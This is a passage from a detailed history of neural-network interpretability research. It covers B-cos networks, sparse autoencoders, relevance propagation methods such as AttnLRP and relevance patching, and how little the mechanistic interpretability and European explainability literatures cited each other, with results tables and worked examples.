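| ResNet-18 | 69.8 | 68.7 | 71.5 | 3.1 times |
| ResNet-50, improved weights | 80.9 | 75.9 | 77.3 | 9.0 times |
| DenseNet-121 | 74.4 | 73.6 | 76.3 | 5.0 times |
| Smallest vision transformer | 70.3 | 60.0 | 69.3 | 9.0 times |
| Largest vision transformer | 75.8 | 75.1 | 75.5 | 1.4 times |

The speed-up measures how much less training a converted network needs to match a B-cos network trained from scratch, excluding the original network's training. It averaged 5.2 times across twelve networks, but two large transformers with extra convolutional layers never matched the accuracy of training from scratch. Five of the twelve converted networks were more accurate than the ordinary originals. Some of that gain probably comes from the additional training, because ResNet-18 improved by a point even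 with B at 1. The improved ResNet-50 lost 3.6 points, which is a better guide to how much accuracy a well-trained network loses when converted.

Arya and colleagues also converted CLIP, a model that can classify images by matching them with captions. Without further training, the better of two converted versions correctly classified about 47 per cent of natural photographs, compared with about 52 per cent for the original.

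The explanations of CLIP's actual output were fairly diffuse, but they located objects better than GradCAM, a popular heatmap method, did on the original model. To get sharper pictures, the researchers explained a different quantity, which gives more weight to the parts of the image most similar to the caption. Those pictures help locate the object, but they no longer explain the score the model computes.

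### B-cos language models

Wang and colleagues adapted language models such as BERT by removing the biases, setting B to 1.5, and combining the conversion with training for a particular task. On film reviews, the B-cos model reached its best performance after about 3,700 training steps, half as many as ordinary BERT needed.

General training on unlabelled text before the task recovered nearly half of the four-point accuracy loss on those reviews, but took more than 30,000 additional steps. The loss on news topics and hate speech was about one point.

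The researchers compared explanations with two tests. In the word-deletion test, a larger fall in confidence is better. The second test joins texts from different classes and measures the share of positive contribution that falls on the right text, with 50 percent expected by chance. It standardises the hybrid-document test that Poerner and colleagues had used in Munich.

| Task | Deletion, best post-hoc | Deletion, B-cos | Joined texts, best post-hoc | Joined texts, B-cos |
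|---|---|---|---|---|
| News topics | 52.2 | 64.2 | 84.5 | 87.9 |
| Film reviews | 58.3 | 75.3 | 71.3 | 70.3 |
| Hate speech | 44.9 | 59.7 | 67.2 | 77.6 |

Each post-hoc score is the best that any of six methods achieved on ordinary BERT. Wang and colleagues call the B-cos explanations consistently more faithful. This is nearly right, but on joined film reviews a sampling method based on Shapley values did slightly better, although it required much more computation. B-cos explanations were at least nine times faster to compute than those from any post-hoc method they timed.

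Five students of computer science or computational linguistics rated explanations of 50 texts from one to five on how well they understood each explanation and how far they agreed with it. B-cos explanations scored significantly higher than three post-hoc methods on both measures. These ratings are evidence that people like the explanations, but they cannot show that the explanations are faithful.

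The most worrying result is that raising B to strengthen alignment made the model easier to explain but also more biased. A larger B makes the model rely on fewer words. In the hate speech data, 49 per cent of test examples containing the word "black" carried the toxic label. Ordinary BERT predicted that label for 53 per cent of these examples, the B-cos model with B at 1.5 for 57 per cent, and the one with B at 2.5 for 74 per cent. Accuracy figures alone would not show this increase in bias. Wang and colleagues argue that clearer explanations make such biases easier to find, which may well be true.

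The published version of the paper goes beyond classification to decoder-only models, the type that generates text and includes pythia-1b. Wang and colleagues describe this work as a first exploration.

### The missing algorithm

A B-cos summary can be exact and still leave out how the network reached its answer. In the Amsterdam arithmetic task, for example, a summary for (5 − ((2 − 3) + 7)) might assign the four numbers contributions of +5, −2, +3 and −7, which add up to −1. Both the recursive and the cumulative strategy are compatible with this summary, so it cannot distinguish them, whereas the diagnostic classifiers did.

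The group has a partial answer. The multiplication can stop at any layer, so researchers can explain a single neuron halfway through the network the same way they explain the output. Böhle and colleagues did this for DenseNet-121 and found neurons that responded to wheels, faces or eyes despite changes in colour, size and pose. Several neurons responded to watermarks, the same kind of cue that had misled the Berlin group's horse classifier. Like the early work on InceptionV1, these explanations show what a neuron detects.

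B-cos explanations do not show why the network combined its parts as it did on a given input. That information is in the cosines, which the explanations treat as fixed numbers. The matrix of a B-cos transformer also treats the attention weights as fixed, so, like Anthropic's attribution graphs, it cannot show why a head attended where it did.

So the objection succeeds against the claim that a B-cos matrix explains the network's whole computation in a way a person could use. It is weaker against the narrower claim that the matrix gives an exact account of the inputs, which is all a heatmap of pixels can offer.

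### Adding sparse autoencoders

By 2024 the Saarbrücken researchers were borrowing sparse autoencoders from mechanistic interpretability to find which concepts a network uses. In *Discover-then-Name*, Rao, Mahajan and colleagues (2024) applied one to an ordinary CLIP model without B-cos units. They wanted to improve concept bottleneck models, which first detect a set of named concepts in an image and then classify it from those concepts alone. Researchers usually choose the concepts in advance, and the network may be unable to detect some of them.

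Rao and colleagues reversed the order by finding features before naming them. They trained a sparse autoencoder on CLIP's representations of a large image collection. CLIP places images and words in the same space, so each feature could automatically take the name of the nearest word in a list of the 20,000 most common English words. They then trained a linear classifier on the named features. In one example, "colourful", "spheres" and "fence" together lead to the answer "ball pit".

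The same features were used for four classification tasks. In a user study, people found them considerably easier to interpret than CLIP's own neurons. The names were less reliable when no word in the list was close to the feature, and those features also tended to be less coherent. The larger limitation is that only the last step can be inspected. The explanation starts from a feature such as "spheres" and does not cover how CLIP detected spheres.

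Parchami-Araghi, Rao and colleagues (*FaCT*, 2025) closed that gap by putting sparse autoencoders inside a B-cos network. They themselves write that plain B-cos models highlight important pixels but do not explain which concepts the models use.

In FaCT, the autoencoder is part of the network, and later layers receive only the activations it rebuilds from its features, which the researchers call concepts. The encoder has no biases, so the network's computation still reduces to matrices. This makes the score for a class the exact sum of the concepts' contributions, and each concept's activation the exact sum of contributions from pixels. For a picture of a school bus, a concept for the colour yellow supplied 4.3 per cent of the score. A later layer has a concept for wheels that contributes to the scores of other classes as well. The researchers can also calculate how much concepts in one layer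 contribute to those in another.

This resembles an attribution graph, but FaCT needs no error terms because the later layers receive only what the autoencoder reconstructs. However, the explanation applies to a new network, which may be less accurate than the original. Parchami-Araghi and colleagues describe its accuracy on ImageNet as competitive.

They also needed a way to judge the concepts. Existing tests compare a concept with parts that people have marked in photographs, but nobody had marked ship masts or the white blaze on a dog's face. Instead, for each image that activates a concept, they average the features that DINOv2, a separate vision model, produces over the pixels responsible. They then measure how similar these averages are across images and subtract the score of a random concept. By this measure their concepts were more consistent than those of earlier methods, and users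 found them more interpretable. However, the measure relies on DINOv2, which is itself unexplained.

FaCT therefore supplies the intermediate steps that plain B-cos leaves out, though only for one image at a time. It also inherits the weakness of the B-cos unit, since a concept can reduce a later unit's output by lowering that unit's cosine and still receive a contribution of zero. Switching the concept off and measuring the change would detect this effect, so interventions are still needed even though the sums are exact.

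### Designs from Anthropic and OpenAI

The hub laboratories have also changed networks to make them easier to understand, but with the aim of studying circuits. Anthropic's softmax linear unit (2022) replaces the activation function in a language model's blocks of neurons. It multiplies each neuron's value by that neuron's share of a softmax, the formula that turns scores into proportions. If one of two neurons has a value of 3 and the other 0, the first becomes about 2.86. If both have a value of 3, each becomes 1.5. Spreading a feature over several neurons therefore weakens the signal, which favors giving the feature its own neuron.

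The B-cos unit encourages weights to align with inputs, so that a person can read the whole matrix as a picture, whereas the softmax linear unit encourages features to align with neurons to make individual neurons easier to interpret. Anthropic reported that more neurons had a recognisable meaning with the softmax linear unit, with little or no loss in performance. It also found signs that other features had become harder to detect, so the unit reduced superposition without eliminating it.

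OpenAI's weight-sparse transformers, from 2025, go further. Training forces most of the weights to zero, which leaves each neuron with only a few connections. For simple tasks, the researchers could isolate circuits small enough to read connection by connection. This approach is the most direct answer to the complaint that a summary omits the algorithm, but it also has the largest drawbacks. Making the weights sparser made a model of a given size less capable, and OpenAI had difficulty keeping models interpretable beyond tens of millions of non-zero weights.

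## How little the literatures cited each other, 2020 to 2024

By 2024 the Saarbrücken group was using sparse autoencoders, so it was clearly reading work from the hub laboratories. It is less clear how much the hub laboratories read work from Saarbrücken, Berlin or Amsterdam. Nobody seems to have published a count of citations between mechanistic interpretability and any of the three European traditions. The available evidence consists of complaints from researchers who felt ignored, a long critique by an AI safety researcher, and citation studies designed to answer other questions.

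### Four meanings of "mechanistic"

Anyone counting citations would first have to decide which papers are mechanistic. Saphra and Wiegreffe found that researchers use the word in four ways:

- Narrow technical: the study identifies causal mechanisms inside a network.
- Broad technical: the study describes a network's internals in any way.
- Narrow cultural: the study comes from the mechanistic interpretability community, whatever its methods.
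- Broad cultural: the study is about interpretability, especially of language models.

The choice of definition can reverse the result. The 2018 agreement study by Giulianelli and colleagues in Amsterdam intervened on an LSTM's activations, so it fits both technical definitions well. A count based on those definitions would place the study inside the field that supposedly ignored it. Only the narrow cultural definition separates the two groups, and it requires deciding which community researchers belong to. Saphra and Wiegreffe decided this by asking whether a paper's lead authors had entered research through the mechanistic or AI safety community, or had close ties to the Association for Computational Linguistics (ACL), which runs the main conferences on language processing.

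Researchers inside the community also found it hard to distinguish mechanistic interpretability from other work by method. Neel Nanda, one of its leading members, wrote in a popular 2022 guide that the field "feels distinct" because of its culture and research taste. He counted activation patching as mechanistic, but not the paper he credited with the technique, which used it to edit facts stored in a language model. Saphra and Wiegreffe point out that groups led by Vig and by Geiger had already applied patching to neural networks in 2020.

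Their history also suggests that the three European lines have different grounds for complaint. Researchers in these lines regard the mechanistic approach as new and important in image research. When its founders turned to language models in 2021, they joined a field that already studied neurons, attention heads and internal representations. Amsterdam researchers could therefore say that others had rediscovered their work, while those in Berlin and Saarbrücken could more plausibly complain of being overlooked.

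### Complaints of rediscovery

Saphra and Wiegreffe quote six researchers who complained on social media in 2023 and 2024. Yonatan Belinkov, who wrote the review of probing classifiers, praised a new paper on reading and controlling a language model's representations but objected that it did not engage with about five years of earlier work. Jacob Andreas joked that it was "that time of the year when we reinvent probing again". Michael Saxon wrote that some people studying large language models did not engage meaningfully with the ACL literature.

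Some of the posts were partly positive. Yoav Artzi said one result reminded him of an example from 2014 and was probably not new, but that current models probably did it much better. Tim Davidson found it exciting and concerning to watch the mechanistic community rediscover facts about the geometry of representations.

Six posts cannot show how often authors left out relevant work, since people rarely post about a paper with a good bibliography, but they do show which work the critics had in mind. Probing comes up explicitly, and the five years of neglected research that Belinkov described would have included much more of it. None of the quoted posts mentions LRP or B-cos networks.

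Saphra and Wiegreffe provide better evidence by matching particular ideas with earlier work. In 2024, for example, researchers called for causal tests of the features that sparse autoencoders find. Giulianelli and colleagues had run such tests in 2018 on the features their probes found, and Elazar and colleagues did so in 2020. Language researchers had also been working on sparse representations of words since at least 2018, five years before Anthropic's results made sparse autoencoders popular.

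These parallels show that the work overlapped, but they don't show whether later papers cited earlier ones. Saphra and Wiegreffe also noticed that popular tutorials and guides to mechanistic interpretability often begin their coverage of language models in 2021 or 2022. A student who relied on one of these would miss the arithmetic experiment, the agreement study and attention rollout, which all appeared by 2020.

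### Casper's critique and the replies

A similar criticism came from inside AI safety in February 2023, when Stephen Casper published *The Engineer's Interpretability Sequence (EIS) I*, the first of twelve posts on the forum LessWrong. In the fifth, he argued that interpretability researchers concerned with AI safety formed a small, closely connected community that had reinvented or renamed several existing ideas. He had co-written a survey of the wider field in 2022. Only one of its 21 subsections on methods was about circuits, and work from the safety community made up a significant part of just four.

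Superposition was Casper's most detailed example. Researchers had been studying "entangled" representations, in which different properties are mixed across a network's neurons, since at least 2012. In 2016 Arora and colleagues used both "polysemous" and "superposition" in a study of how word representations combine several meanings. "Zoom In", by Olah and colleagues, mentioned entanglement in 2020, but according to Casper it did so without a citation. He thought the new vocabulary had split researchers working on the same problem into two groups that did not read each other's work. He said Anthropic's 2022 paper on superposition discussed the earlier literature much more thoroughly.

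Casper overstates the match between superposition and entanglement. Three properties can be entangled across three neurons, whereas superposition requires more features than neurons. But superposition is also an older idea than the circuits programme. Casper cites a 1989 paper by Thorpe about codes that hold more concepts than they have dimensions. The idea's age does not make Anthropic's experiments on it redundant.

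Casper also thought Anthropic's paper on the softmax linear unit, which makes the neurons in a layer compete, gave too little credit to earlier work of this kind. AlexNet, a well-known image network from 2012, had already used a form of competition between neurons.

Casper's remarks on probing are the most relevant to the Amsterdam line. In 2022 Burns and colleagues trained a classifier on a language model's activations to detect when the model would give dishonest answers, a method they called contrast-consistent search. Casper thought "contrastive probing" would be a better name, and noted that Burns and colleagues called their classifier a probe without discussing the probing literature. Amsterdam was only one source of that literature, so even a thorough discussion might not have cited Hupkes and colleagues.

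Casper also found it odd that AI safety researchers worked almost entirely on networks that were already trained. Methods that make a network easier to understand during training can usually be combined with methods applied afterwards, so he saw an easy opportunity. B-cos networks, published the year before, are a good example of the work he wanted to see, but he mentioned neither them nor LRP in the post. He may have known little about them, even though he was looking for neglected research, or he may have had examples closer to his argument.

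Several readers agreed with him. One said that researchers in value learning (inferring what people want) also tended to ignore outside work, and another said the same about research on causality.

The most informative exchange concerned causal scrubbing, a method for testing a proposed explanation of a network's behaviour. A reader pointed out that Geiger, Icard and Potts had published closely related work on causal abstraction, which tests whether a simple causal model matches a network's internal computation. A co-author of the causal scrubbing work replied that they had known the earlier research well and thought their own differed in important ways, but had forgotten to cite it and hoped to correct this in a forthcoming paper. Citation counts alone cannot distinguish such an oversight from unfamiliarity with the research.

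Other readers disputed the charge itself. Casper had argued that explaining a circuit amounts to writing a program that matches it, so researchers should learn from the established field of program synthesis. One reader called this possible but far from obvious, and another pointed out that Olah and Nanda had already discussed the analogy with reverse-engineering software. Some also defended reinvention, arguing that a new description of an old idea can make it easier to use.

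In the most demanding reply, a commenter wrote that different groups often study the same thing under different names and that somebody in academia is always complaining about missing citations. The commenter asked for cases in which an earlier paper had made the same points with very similar experiments. Casper answered that the missing citations worried him less than the confusing and redundant line of research that followed. His answer does not fully meet the request. Nanda's attribution of activation patching to a 2022 paper comes closer, because the same technique had appeared two years earlier.

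### What the citation studies measured

A citation study could replace these anecdotes with numbers, but its results would depend on which papers it included. For *Trends in Explainable AI (XAI) Literature*, Jacovi (2023) collected 5,199 papers published up to the end of 2022. He began with papers whose titles and abstracts matched at least two keywords, such as "explainable AI", "feature attribution" and "saliency", then added papers from existing reading lists and followed citations to find more. His keywords did not include "mechanistic", "circuit" or "probing", and he warned that the collection probably missed papers that used different terminology.

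The collection does show that LRP was well known within explainable AI, so if researchers at the hub laboratories did not cite it, the reason was not obscurity. The 2015 paper is among the ten computer science papers that the collection's own computer science papers cite most. It accounts for 0.5 per cent of those citations, and the most cited paper accounts for 1.4 per cent.

Jacovi acknowledges that the data are noisy. For example, *When Explanations Lie*, the mathematical critique of LRP and related methods by Sixt and his co-authors, is listed under psychology.

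Eoghan Cunningham and Derek Greene started from this collection in 2024 to look for silos within explainable AI. They built citation networks that grew over time and grouped papers that cited the same sources and were cited by the same later work. This is a sensible way to find research areas that don't exchange ideas, because it defines the areas by citations rather than by labels chosen beforehand. But the starting papers favour authors who describe their work as explainable AI. Many circuit researchers did not, so the method is poorly suited to measuring how isolated they were.

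In *From Insights to Actions*, Mosbach, Gautam and colleagues (2024) built a citation graph from all papers published from 2018 to 2023 at ACL and EMNLP, the two leading conferences in natural language processing, plus every paper that those papers cited or that cited them. The graph contained 185,384 papers. The conferences had already labelled the initial papers by topic, including 477 on "interpretability and analysis", and a classifier predicted labels for the rest. The classifier was 78 and 88 per cent accurate on two other sets of papers with known labels.

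A citation analysis found that interpretability research was not isolated from the rest of this field, since most citations to interpretability papers came from papers on other topics. It also compared interpretability papers with papers on other topics from the same year. For 2023, it estimated a 57 per cent chance that a randomly chosen interpretability paper had more citations than a randomly chosen machine translation paper.

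Their survey of 138 people gave similar results. Of these, 61 per cent did not work on interpretability, but the typical respondent in that group sometimes used its concepts. Respondents also named papers that had influenced their own research, and about a quarter of the 29 papers named more than once involved probing. The sample leaned towards doctoral students (41 per cent), and people interested in interpretability were probably more likely to respond.

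Mosbach and colleagues put probing, circuits and many other kinds of analysis under a single label, so these results do not measure the gap with mechanistic interpretability. Their starting set leaves out the main machine learning conferences and the BlackboxNLP workshop, where Giulianelli and colleagues presented the agreement study. Mosbach and colleagues warn that they may have missed influential mechanistic work on forums and on Anthropic's website.

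Mosbach and colleagues did find signs that language researchers read mechanistic interpretability work. Their examples of influential interpretability research include Elhage and colleagues' description of the residual stream, from Anthropic, and Kevin Wang and colleagues' circuit for indirect objects. The complaints were mostly about how little mechanistic interpretability drew on language research, which Mosbach and colleagues did not measure.

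Searching for the field's name is an unreliable way to find its literature. When Kowalska and Kwaśnicka searched for "mechanistic interpretability" alone, they found mostly medical research, including a study of brain tumours. When they added "machine learning", they found only 23 publications for 2024. They add that many people who work on related topics may not know the term.

More recent labelling could make it easier to count citations between the literatures directly. In *Position* (2026), a survey of explainability research, a language model answered a fixed list of questions about each paper, including whether it claimed to be mainly about mechanistic interpretability. The survey identified 108 papers on interpretability or explainability among the 1,978 accepted at ACL in 2025, and 79 among the 2,871 at CVPR, a leading computer vision conference. The mechanistic share was larger at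 ACL. Matching such labels with the papers' reference lists would give the citation counts, at least for conference papers.

### How to read a missing citation

Any such count would have to allow for publication dates. "Zoom In" appeared in 2020, so it could have cited LRP or the Amsterdam classifiers but not B-cos networks, which came out in 2022. Singh and colleagues, cited by Mosbach and colleagues, found that most of the papers cited in language research had appeared within the previous five years. By that standard, the original LRP paper was already old when Anthropic published its first work on transformers in 2021. A paper might also cite Belinkov's review of probing, which covers the Amsterdam experiments, without citing any Amsterdam paper directly.

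A citation count also needs a baseline. Mosbach and colleagues mention a citation study by Wahle and colleagues, which concluded that language research as a whole had become more insular over time. If Berlin papers rarely cited probing and Amsterdam papers rarely cited B-cos, it would be less remarkable if the hub laboratories rarely cited either.

Attribution research is similarly divided. *Towards Unified Attribution in Explainable AI, Data-Centric AI, and Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) compares methods that attribute a model's behaviour to its inputs, its training data or its internal components. It argues that these methods share core techniques, although different communities have largely studied them in isolation. But it cites Saphra and Wiegreffe on the resulting fragmentation, so it is not fully independent evidence of the gap.

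Some omissions were probably deliberate, since Olah wanted to distance his work from saliency maps. He knew attribution methods well. "The Building Blocks of Interpretability" (2018), which he co-wrote, combined attribution with pictures of what a network's neurons detect, and applied it to hidden layers as well as to pixels. Researchers at Google Brain, where Olah had worked, co-wrote the two 2017 critiques of LRP. Someone who had followed that debate could have left LRP out because they thought it unreliable.

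That would not explain the return to gradient-based attribution, for which Saphra and Wiegreffe cite work from 2023 and 2024. But attribution patching uses the plain gradient, so circuit researchers could adopt it without LRP's special propagation rules.

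## Relevance propagation enters circuit discovery, 2022 to 2026

Attribution patching needs only the plain gradient, which can be badly wrong in a transformer. Researchers in Berlin ran into this problem when they adapted LRP to transformers, and circuit researchers later used part of their solution.

*Analyzing Multi-Head Self-Attention* (2019) used LRP to score a transformer's internal components before circuit research did. It stopped the backward pass partway and measured each attention head's importance by the relevance that had reached it.

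### Where the relevance went

Ali, Schnake and colleagues (2022), in *XAI for Transformers*, a joint paper from Tel Aviv University and TU Berlin, worked out why conservation fails in transformers. They started from gradient times input, which matches the basic LRP rule in ReLU networks, checked whether each component passed on all the relevance it received, and found two that did not.

The more serious loss occurs in layer normalisation, a step that subtracts the mean from a list of activations and divides the result by their standard deviation. The activations 3 and 1, for example, have a mean of 2 and a standard deviation of 1, so their normalised values are 1 and −1. Suppose the output being explained is the first of these, 1. Doubling the activations to 6 and 2 also doubles the standard deviation, so the output is still 1. Gradient-times-input scores add up to the rate at which the output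 changes when all the activations grow in proportion. That rate is zero here, so the scores add up to 0 instead of 1.

In practice, the constant ε added to the variance to prevent division by zero preserves a fraction ε / (variance + ε) of the relevance. If the variance is 1 and ε is one millionth, about one millionth of the relevance remains.

Ali and colleagues solved this by treating the standard deviation as a constant while computing the explanation. With the divisor held at 1, the first output is half the first activation minus half the second. The two activations then contribute 1.5 and −0.5, which add up to 1 again.

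Attention heads cause a different problem. A word can affect the output through both the information it supplies and the attention weights, and the gradient mixes these effects in a way that breaks conservation. Ali and colleagues also froze the attention weights, which turns the head into an ordinary weighted sum. Both changes need only a few extra calls in the code, and the calculation takes no longer than gradient times input.

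They tested the method on nine datasets, including film reviews, tweets and molecules. Starting from an empty input, they restored the words or nodes from most to least relevant and measured how quickly the probability of the correct class rose. A faster rise gives a higher, better score.

| Method | IMDB film reviews | SST-2 film reviews | Hate speech tweets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random order | 0.673 | 0.664 | 0.640 |
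| Attention rollout | 0.738 | 0.713 | 0.659 |
| Gradient times input | 0.920 | 0.847 | 0.772 |
| Attention frozen | 0.911 | 0.855 | 0.797 |
| Normalisation frozen | 0.935 | 0.907 | 0.829 |
| Both frozen | 0.939 | 0.908 | 0.838 |

Most of the improvement comes from freezing normalisation. Freezing attention alone made the IMDB result slightly worse, and adding it to frozen normalisation helped only a little. Freezing attention also means that the query position gets no relevance for its role in setting the attention weights, which is the same gap that frozen attention leaves in Anthropic's attribution graphs.

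### Relevance through the softmax

Ali and colleagues had left the attention weights out of relevance propagation. *AttnLRP* (Achtibat, Vakilzadeh Hatefi and colleagues, 2024), from Fraunhofer HHI and TU Berlin, derived rules to send relevance through those weights as well as through the information a head moves.

Suppose an attention head gives "keys" a weight of 0.75 and "cabinet" a weight of 0.25, and the information at those positions has values of 4 and −1 toward the plural. The output is 3 − 0.25 = 2.75. Freezing attention assigns all the relevance to the information, 3 for "keys" and −0.25 for "cabinet". AttnLRP splits each product evenly between its two factors, so the information gets 1.5 and −0.125, and the attention weights get the same amounts.

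The relevance of the weights then passes back through the softmax, which computed the weights from scores for how well each position matches. If zᵢ is a matching score and sᵢ the resulting weight, the rule is

R(zᵢ) = zᵢ × (R(sᵢ) − sᵢ × Σⱼ R(sⱼ))

With matching scores of 1.1 and 0, "keys" gets a relevance of about 0.52 and "cabinet" gets zero. The other 0.86 goes to a bias term. Achtibat and colleagues defend this loss by pointing out that a softmax produces equal weights even when all its inputs are zero, so part of its output does not come from any input. The 0.52 is then split between the attending position and the position it attends to.

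AttnLRP still treats the divisor in normalisation as a constant, a rule it derives from deep Taylor decomposition with zero as the root point. It also passes relevance unchanged through each neuron's activation function, because the function has only one input. *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models* (2025) notes that early LRP implementations for transformers, including that of Ali and colleagues, lacked this activation rule.

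Achtibat and colleagues tested AttnLRP on Llama 2, Mixtral 8x7B, Flan-T5 and vision transformers. They removed inputs in order of relevance, once starting with the most relevant and once with the least, and used the gap between the two resulting curves to measure faithfulness. They report that AttnLRP beat the existing methods by a large margin and took roughly as much computation as one backward pass.

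A later comparison was less favourable. *When LRP Diverges from Leave-One-Out in Transformers* (You, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) compared both methods on BERT with leave-one-out scores, which measure how much the output changes when one word is removed.

| Method | SST, correlation with leave-one-out | SST, gap between curves | IMDB, correlation with leave-one-out | IMDB, gap between curves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
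| Attention frozen | 0.52 | 0.79 | 0.26 | 6.75 |
| AttnLRP | 0.22 | 0.83 | 0.25 | 6.36 |
| Leave-one-out itself | 1.00 | 0.78 | 1.00 | 3.14 |

The simpler method agreed much better with leave-one-out on the short SST reviews, and about equally well on the longer IMDB ones. Skipping the softmax helped most in BERT's middle and later layers. You et al. suggest that the rule fails because it relies on the slope of the softmax at one point, which gives little information about the effect of removing a word entirely.

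Leave-one-out is a questionable standard for comparison, though. On IMDB, its ranking produced less than half the gap that either LRP method did. Long reviews usually express an opinion several times, so removing any one word may change little. These results are a good reason not to assume that AttnLRP is better because it covers more of the network, but they don't establish which method is better on large language models.

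### Two networks that compute the same function

You and colleagues also proved that AttnLRP violates implementation invariance, the requirement that networks computing the same function get the same explanation. Earlier researchers had found violations in LRP's treatment of ReLUs and a different kind of normalisation. The new proof concerns multiplication, which attention depends on.

The example is a product of three inputs, 2 × 3 × 4 = 24. A network that multiplies 2 by 3 first and then multiplies by 4 splits the relevance of 24 into 12 for the last input and 12 for the product of the first two. The inputs then get 6, 6 and 12. If the network multiplies 3 by 4 first, they get 12, 6 and 6. Both networks compute the same function, but the scores of the first and last inputs are swapped.

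To test this in a trained network, You and colleagues used attention without a softmax, where the order of the two matrix multiplications does not affect the output. They built two networks with the same weights but different orders, both about 85 per cent accurate on small images of handwritten digits. Their AttnLRP scores correlated at only 0.79, and neither set correlated with leave-one-out (0.07 and −0.07). Integrated gradients gave identical explanations for both networks, but these correlated at −0.37 with leave-one-out, so invariance alone does not make an explanation right.

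The rule in AttnLRP suggests a partial answer. Achtibat et al. derived it for products of any number of factors, so treating a product of three as one operation would give every input a relevance of 8. You et al. similarly recommend passing relevance through larger blocks of attention at once, but someone still has to decide where each block begins and ends. Ordinary attention also has a softmax between its two multiplications, which prevents the reordering. The proof therefore exposes a flaw in the rule but doesn't show how much that flaw distorts explanations of ordinary transformers.

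Whether invariance is desirable depends on what the explanation is for. Someone who wants to know which inputs mattered should get the same answer for both networks. But a circuit researcher wants to know that one network computes 2 × 3 as an intermediate step and the other computes 3 × 4, so scores for internal components should differ between the two. Leave-one-out scores for the inputs cannot reveal this difference.

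### Relevance for internal units

LRP computes a score for every hidden neuron as it works back to the input, but the early heatmaps showed only the input scores. In 2023 Achtibat and other Berlin researchers used the hidden neurons' scores in concept relevance propagation. The method selects a hidden unit, sets the relevance of the other units in its layer to zero, and continues the backward pass. The resulting heatmap shows which parts of the input contributed to the output through that unit.

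In the small network used to explain LRP's rules, input a₂ had no relevance because the 2 it received from h₁ and the −2 from h₂ cancelled out. An ordinary heatmap would leave a₂ blank, while separate heatmaps for h₁ and h₂ would show both contributions.

Achtibat and colleagues extended this approach to language models. They ranked neurons by relevance, collected the texts that most strongly activated a chosen neuron, and ran AttnLRP from that neuron to find the words responsible. One neuron in Phi-1.5, a small language model, responded to references to coldness, and its output weights favoured words about ice, cold places and winter sports. In another demonstration, they changed the model's prediction from "Arctic" to "Desert" or "Candy Store" by switching off the corresponding neuron and activating others. This is the kind of causal evidence circuit researchers ask for, although it comes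 from an example chosen for illustration.

Berlin researchers also used LRP to extract circuits by pruning. In June 2025 Vakilzadeh Hatefi and colleagues published a method that uses relevance scores to decide which parts of a language model to remove. Pruning with scores from general text produces a smaller model, while pruning with scores from examples of one behaviour leaves a candidate circuit for that behaviour. If the pruned network still performs the task, the remaining parts are enough to perform it, but the full network may also have other ways of doing so, as GPT-2 small does with its backup heads.

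### Replacing the gradient

*RelP* (Rezaei Jafari, Eberle and colleagues, August 2025) cites the pruning work but stays within the framework of activation patching. It is the clearest meeting of the two traditions. Farnoush Rezaei Jafari and Oliver Eberle work at TU Berlin, and Ashkan Khakzar works at Oxford. The fourth author, Neel Nanda, introduced attribution patching. Rezaei Jafari carried out the foundational experiments during MATS, a mentoring programme for AI safety research.

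Their method, relevance patching, changes one term in the formula for attribution patching:

(patch value of c − original value of c) × ρ

Attribution patching uses the gradient for ρ. Relevance patching uses the component's relevance divided by its activation, and takes no more passes through the model than attribution patching.

In a ReLU network without normalisation, the basic LRP rule makes ρ equal to the gradient, so any improvement over the gradient must come from LRP's special rules. Rezaei Jafari and colleagues used three of these rules, which freeze the divisors in normalisation, treat the activation functions as fixed multipliers, and halve the relevance wherever a network multiplies two signals together. They did not freeze the attention weights.

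The rule for activation functions can make a large difference. GPT-2 uses GELU, a smooth relative of ReLU that multiplies its input by a factor between 0 and 1. At an input of −1, the factor is 0.16 but the gradient is −0.08. If patching raises the input from −1 to 2, the output rises by 2.11. The gradient predicts a fall of 0.25. Relevance patching, which keeps the factor fixed at 0.16, predicts a rise of 0.48, which is in the right direction but less than a quarter of the actual change.

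Rezaei Jafari and colleagues tested relevance patching on the indirect-object task. They built 100 pairs of prompts in which the two names swap roles, and ran activation patching, attribution patching and relevance patching on eight models. The table shows how closely attribution patching (first) and relevance patching (second) correlated with activation patching.

| Model | Outputs of neuron blocks | Attention outputs | Residual stream |
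|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 0.195 → 0.992 | 0.979 → 0.962 | 0.753 → 0.968 |
| GPT-2 Medium | 0.551 → 0.993 | 0.961 → 0.982 | 0.671 → 0.884 |
| GPT-2 Large | 0.006 → 0.956 | 0.461 → 0.965 | 0.740 → 0.853 |
| Pythia-70M | 0.507 → 0.967 | 0.981 → 0.986 | 0.728 → 0.898 |
| Pythia-410M | 0.501 → 0.948 | 0.879 → 0.903 | 0.695 → 0.874 |
| Qwen2-0.5B | 0.717 → 0.981 | 0.933 → 0.965 | 0.684 → 0.922 |
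| Qwen2-7B | 0.471 → 0.622 | 0.395 → 0.569 | 0.230 → 0.549 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 0.910 → 0.952 | 0.942 → 0.956 | 0.391 → 0.769 |

Relevance patching did better than attribution patching in 23 of the 24 comparisons. The rise in correlation from 0.006 to 0.956 in GPT-2 Large, featured in the paper's summary, is the most extreme case. Attribution patching's correlation on neuron blocks was more typically about 0.5. Gains on attention outputs were mostly small because attribution patching already worked well there, and in GPT-2 Small the correlation fell slightly.

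Relevance patching reached a correlation of only 0.55 to 0.62 on Qwen2-7B, the largest model in the experiment. This matters because people need fast estimates most for large models, since they can often run activation patching itself on small ones. Correlation also doesn't measure the scale of the estimates, so a method could score well while estimating every effect as ten times too small. The experiment also compares relevance patching only with the original form of attribution patching, although Nanda and others had published an improved version in 2024.

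A second experiment compared relevance patching with integrated gradients, a stronger competitor. The task was to find circuits for subject-verb agreement in Pythia-70M, built from sparse-autoencoder features that Marks and colleagues had trained. Relevance patching found circuits that were about as faithful with a single backward pass, while integrated gradients needed ten steps for each estimate. Relevance patching did better when the circuits consisted of ordinary neurons. About 100 features accounted for most of the model's performance, while it took roughly 1,500 neurons to account for half.

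### Circuits built from ordinary neurons

*Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) argues that the gap between 100 features and 1,500 neurons, which looks like a strong argument for sparse autoencoders, comes largely from measuring in the wrong place. The researchers work at Stanford and at Transluce, a research organisation that studies AI systems.

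A block of neurons computes one value for each neuron, then mixes these values through a matrix and adds the result to the residual stream. Earlier comparisons had used the mixed values. Arora and colleagues used the values from before the mixing, reasoning that the activation function acts on each neuron separately and so makes the neurons more likely to have separate meanings. In Meta's Llama 3.1 8B, this change made agreement circuits about a hundred times smaller, even with integrated gradients.

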